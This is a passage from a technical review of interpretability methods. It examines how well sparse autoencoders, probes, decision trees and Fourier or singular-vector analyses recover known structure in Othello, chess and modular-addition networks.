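Together, the SAE features contain most of the Othello board, but few correspond to a single square. This largely explains why the scores seem to conflict with the early test, which looked for single features.

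The coverage figures may be too low. Cao and colleagues' version of the test includes the 64 "empty" states in the average and always counts them as zero, so coverage on Othello cannot exceed 0.667. They kept this flaw to keep their scores comparable with the earlier ones. If it also affects the 0.52 in the table, the best features average 0.78 on the other states.

The random-weight baseline matters more for some concepts than for others. The best single feature for whether the player to move still has a queen scored 0.96 on the trained chess network and 0.93 on the random one, probably because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on. Pieces that haven't moved cause a similar problem. An SAE on the chess network's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction, but 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted.

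The best scores also come from using labels to choose among hundreds of SAEs. A researcher without labels would have to choose by how accurately an SAE reconstructs the activations and how few features it uses at a time. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs that balanced the two well also had the best board scores. However, these two criteria showed no difference between SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features, although the larger ones recovered more of the board.

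The type of SAE matters too. Cao and colleagues compared eight types at roughly the same sparsity, with 184 to 260 of 8,192 features active on average. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so someone who picked the wrong type would have found much less of the board.

They then ran their illegal-move detector on the SAE features, and the best SAE raised its AUROC from about 0.68 to about 0.75. The detector itself uses no labels, but identifying the best of the eight SAEs required knowing which moves were illegal.

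### A comparison by layer

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with linear probes throughout an eight-layer Othello network. For each of ten random seeds, they took the 50 SAE features that best classified the state of a square, with a minimum AUROC of 0.7, and counted how often each square appeared. Corners and edges dominated in the first layer, and central squares became more prominent in the second and fourth. For the probes, they counted the MLP neurons whose weights resembled the "my colour" direction for each square, and the resulting maps had no clear pattern.

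Du and colleagues concluded that SAEs give a clearer view of what each layer learns. Their comparison is weak evidence for this because one map counts features that classify squares, while the other counts neurons that resemble a probe. A fairer test would have scored the SAE features and the probes on the same classification task.

They also looked for the concept of a stable disc, one that no later move can flip, which earlier work on the network had not examined. Features that predicted stability were most common in the second to fourth layers, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.95 for a corner. But they mislabelled some discs, because they counted any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever the colours. If White holds a corner and Black holds the next square along the edge, White can flip the black disc by playing on its other side.

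Du and colleagues acknowledged that the features might respond to simpler arrangements of corners and edges, and that the results varied between seeds. Even with better labels, they would still have been searching for a concept chosen in advance.

### The labels behind the scores

The board scores depend on Nanda's earlier discovery. Karvonen and colleagues labelled discs "mine" and "yours" because earlier work had shown that these labels suit the network, and Cao and colleagues did the same. Karvonen's group acknowledged that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. A reconstruction score of 0.95 therefore shows that the relative board is present in the features, but not whether anyone would have noticed it there without Nanda's discovery.

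The scores don't distinguish the relative encoding from the absolute one. Karvonen and colleagues read the activations only at positions just before White's moves, to avoid complications from the changing perspective. "Mine" always means white in those positions, so labels for black and white would have produced the same scores. A direct test would score the same features with both sets of labels on both players' turns.

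The researchers do report that the features they could interpret are usually relative to the player whose turn it is. For example, one chess feature responds to a knight on E2 on Black's turn and to a knight on the mirror-image square, E7, on White's. They suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank. They already knew about relative encodings, and a reader who did not might have recorded the feature as a detector for two separate squares.

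The same problem would arise with an Othello feature for "E2 is mine". On the boards where it is most active, E2 would hold a black disc about half the time and a white disc otherwise, so a reader would probably conclude that the feature detects whether E2 is filled. To find the real concept, they would have to notice that the feature stays inactive on many boards where E2 is filled, then sort the examples by whose turn it is. Nanda had to do much the same with neuron L5N1393.

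An SAE would still have made his discovery less dependent on luck. He reached that neuron through one arbitrary pair of games, while an SAE supplies thousands of candidates at once, many of them tied to a few squares. Knowing what a feature does later in the network also helps. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced the logits of an Othello network back to the features that produced them. A reader who saw that an "E2" feature raised the logit for C0 (with columns counted from 0) only when D1 held a disc of the other colour would be close to the rule for trapping discs. That rule is easiest to state in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

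### Automating the description

A program could sort the examples instead. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried this on a network trained on six-by-six Othello. Linear probes were again more accurate for the relative encoding, reaching 98.0% at best against 75.5% for black and white. Zhang trained SAEs on the residual stream, and also trained transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate an MLP. Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each feature, choosing from about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game.

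The descriptions included both "black" and "white" and "mine" and "theirs" for every square, so the fitting procedure selected between the two encodings. This is closer to discovery than scoring against one set of labels. For one transcoder feature in the fifth layer, the best decision tree tested only whether a particular square held an opponent's disc, and its F1 was 0.959.

In one game, Zhang switched off ten SAE features related to an opponent's disc on another square. The probability the model gave to moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, compared with 20.4% after a change to an unrelated feature. All six interventions in the thesis used this game, so they show that some features affect the output but not how typical those features are.

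The procedure could select "opponent's disc" because Zhang had put it on the list. With only colour and turn available, a tree could still express the idea as "black on White's turn, or white on Black's turn". However, the usual methods build a tree one question at a time, picking whichever question helps most immediately. As with the linear probes, neither colour nor turn helps by itself when all four combinations are equally common, so these methods may never find the right tree.

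The trees in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* depended on their inputs in the same way. If they had received black and white instead of "mine" and "theirs", and no direct record of whose turn it was, four questions would rarely have been enough to express the rule for a neuron like L5N1393. Many neurons would have seemed to follow no simple rule.

The features that Zhang's method failed to describe may be the best place to look for new concepts. About 13% of transcoder features and 20% of SAE features matched none of the descriptions well, even when Zhang replaced the single tree with a forest of 100 trees. Zhang concluded that the list of descriptions was a bigger limitation than the trees. A concept that nobody had anticipated would fall into this group, but so would features that have no simple meaning. The method can show researchers which features the current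 descriptions don't cover, but researchers still have to think of the new descriptions themselves.

Clear descriptions also became rarer in later layers. Trees described 35.8% of SAE features with an F1 above 0.99 in the first layer, 10.2% in the fifth and 6.8% in the last. The linear probe for the relative board was most accurate in the fifth layer. A probe can therefore read the board almost perfectly from a layer even when most of that layer's SAE features have no short description in terms of the board.

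### Circles and singular vectors in addition networks

Principal component analysis revealed circles in addition networks before anyone had worked out the algorithm, although the first two components didn't form a circle in Nanda's network. The method works best when one frequency is stronger than the others, because the first two components are then usually that frequency's cosine and sine.

The method is less reliable when several frequencies are about equally strong. Five equally strong frequencies take up ten dimensions with equal variance, and any set of perpendicular axes in that space is as good as any other. Each component may then mix several waves, so there may be no pair that gives a circle.

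Even a perfect circle needs interpretation. At frequency 52, one of the key frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the numbers appear around the circle in the order 0, 50, 100, 37, 87, 24. A reader has to notice that each step adds 50 mod 113. Plotting the cosine against the numbers in their usual order isn't much clearer, because the first few values are

1, −0.97, 0.88, −0.73, 0.54, −0.31, 0.07.

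This looks more like a fading zigzag than a wave. But at frequency 14, each cycle takes about eight numbers and is easy to see.

Singular vectors, which break a weight matrix into its independent directions, can show how many directions a network uses. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition have low-rank solutions, which use few such directions, and sparse Fourier features. The rank comes directly from the weights, but the sparsity appears only after someone rewrites the weights as waves. A low rank strongly suggests that there is some structure to find, but it isn't enough to identify that structure. For example, the rank of 17 in the permutation networks made sense only to people who knew that 17 is 16 + 1 in representation theory.

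Once someone has chosen the Fourier basis, the rest of the analysis is routine. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained one transformer and two MLPs on addition mod 97 and applied the Fourier transform to their embeddings. Five frequencies contained 98.5% of the energy in the transformer and about 75% in the MLPs, whereas any five would contain roughly 10% in random embeddings. One of the transformer's five is frequency 0, which is a constant. The paper calls sparse Fourier representations universal in networks that have grokked this task, but one run of each type is little evidence for so broad a claim.

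*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) applied a less familiar tool, the empirical neural tangent kernel, to an MLP and a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The kernel is a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, which measures how similarly small changes to the weights would affect the network's outputs on the two. The paper computed the table's eigenvectors, which are its main patterns, and its eigenvalues, which give the strengths of those patterns.

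The eigenvalues in the MLP drop sharply in places, and these drops suggest which patterns belong together without any labels. The study took one such group, patterns 57 to 112 in the list, and tracked its alignment with the waves in *a* + *b* through training. It treated the waves as the known answer, so this too tests whether the method can recover something already known. Someone with only the patterns would still have to decide what to compare them with.

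### What a sparse autoencoder would do with a circle

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no test of SAEs on modular addition. Their training objective suggests that they would show the waves poorly.

Suppose an embedding consists of five circles of radius 1, one for each key frequency. An SAE could represent it with features for the positive and negative halves of every cosine and sine. Each number would then activate about ten features, with activations adding up to about 6.4 on average. Alternatively, the SAE could have one feature for each of the 113 numbers, pointing in the direction of that number's embedding. Only one feature would be active at a time, with an activation of √5, or about 2.2.

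Both versions can copy the embedding perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which has one feature per number. The encoder can compute these features with a simple threshold because, with the five key frequencies at equal strength, a number's embedding has a dot product of 5 with itself and at most about 2.6 with any other number's.

The features would then be easy to interpret, but the reader would learn almost nothing from them. A typical description would be "the number is 20", which is already in the input. The waves would appear only in the relations between the 113 directions, and someone would have to plot those directions against one another to see them, as Liu and colleagues did with the embeddings themselves in 2022.
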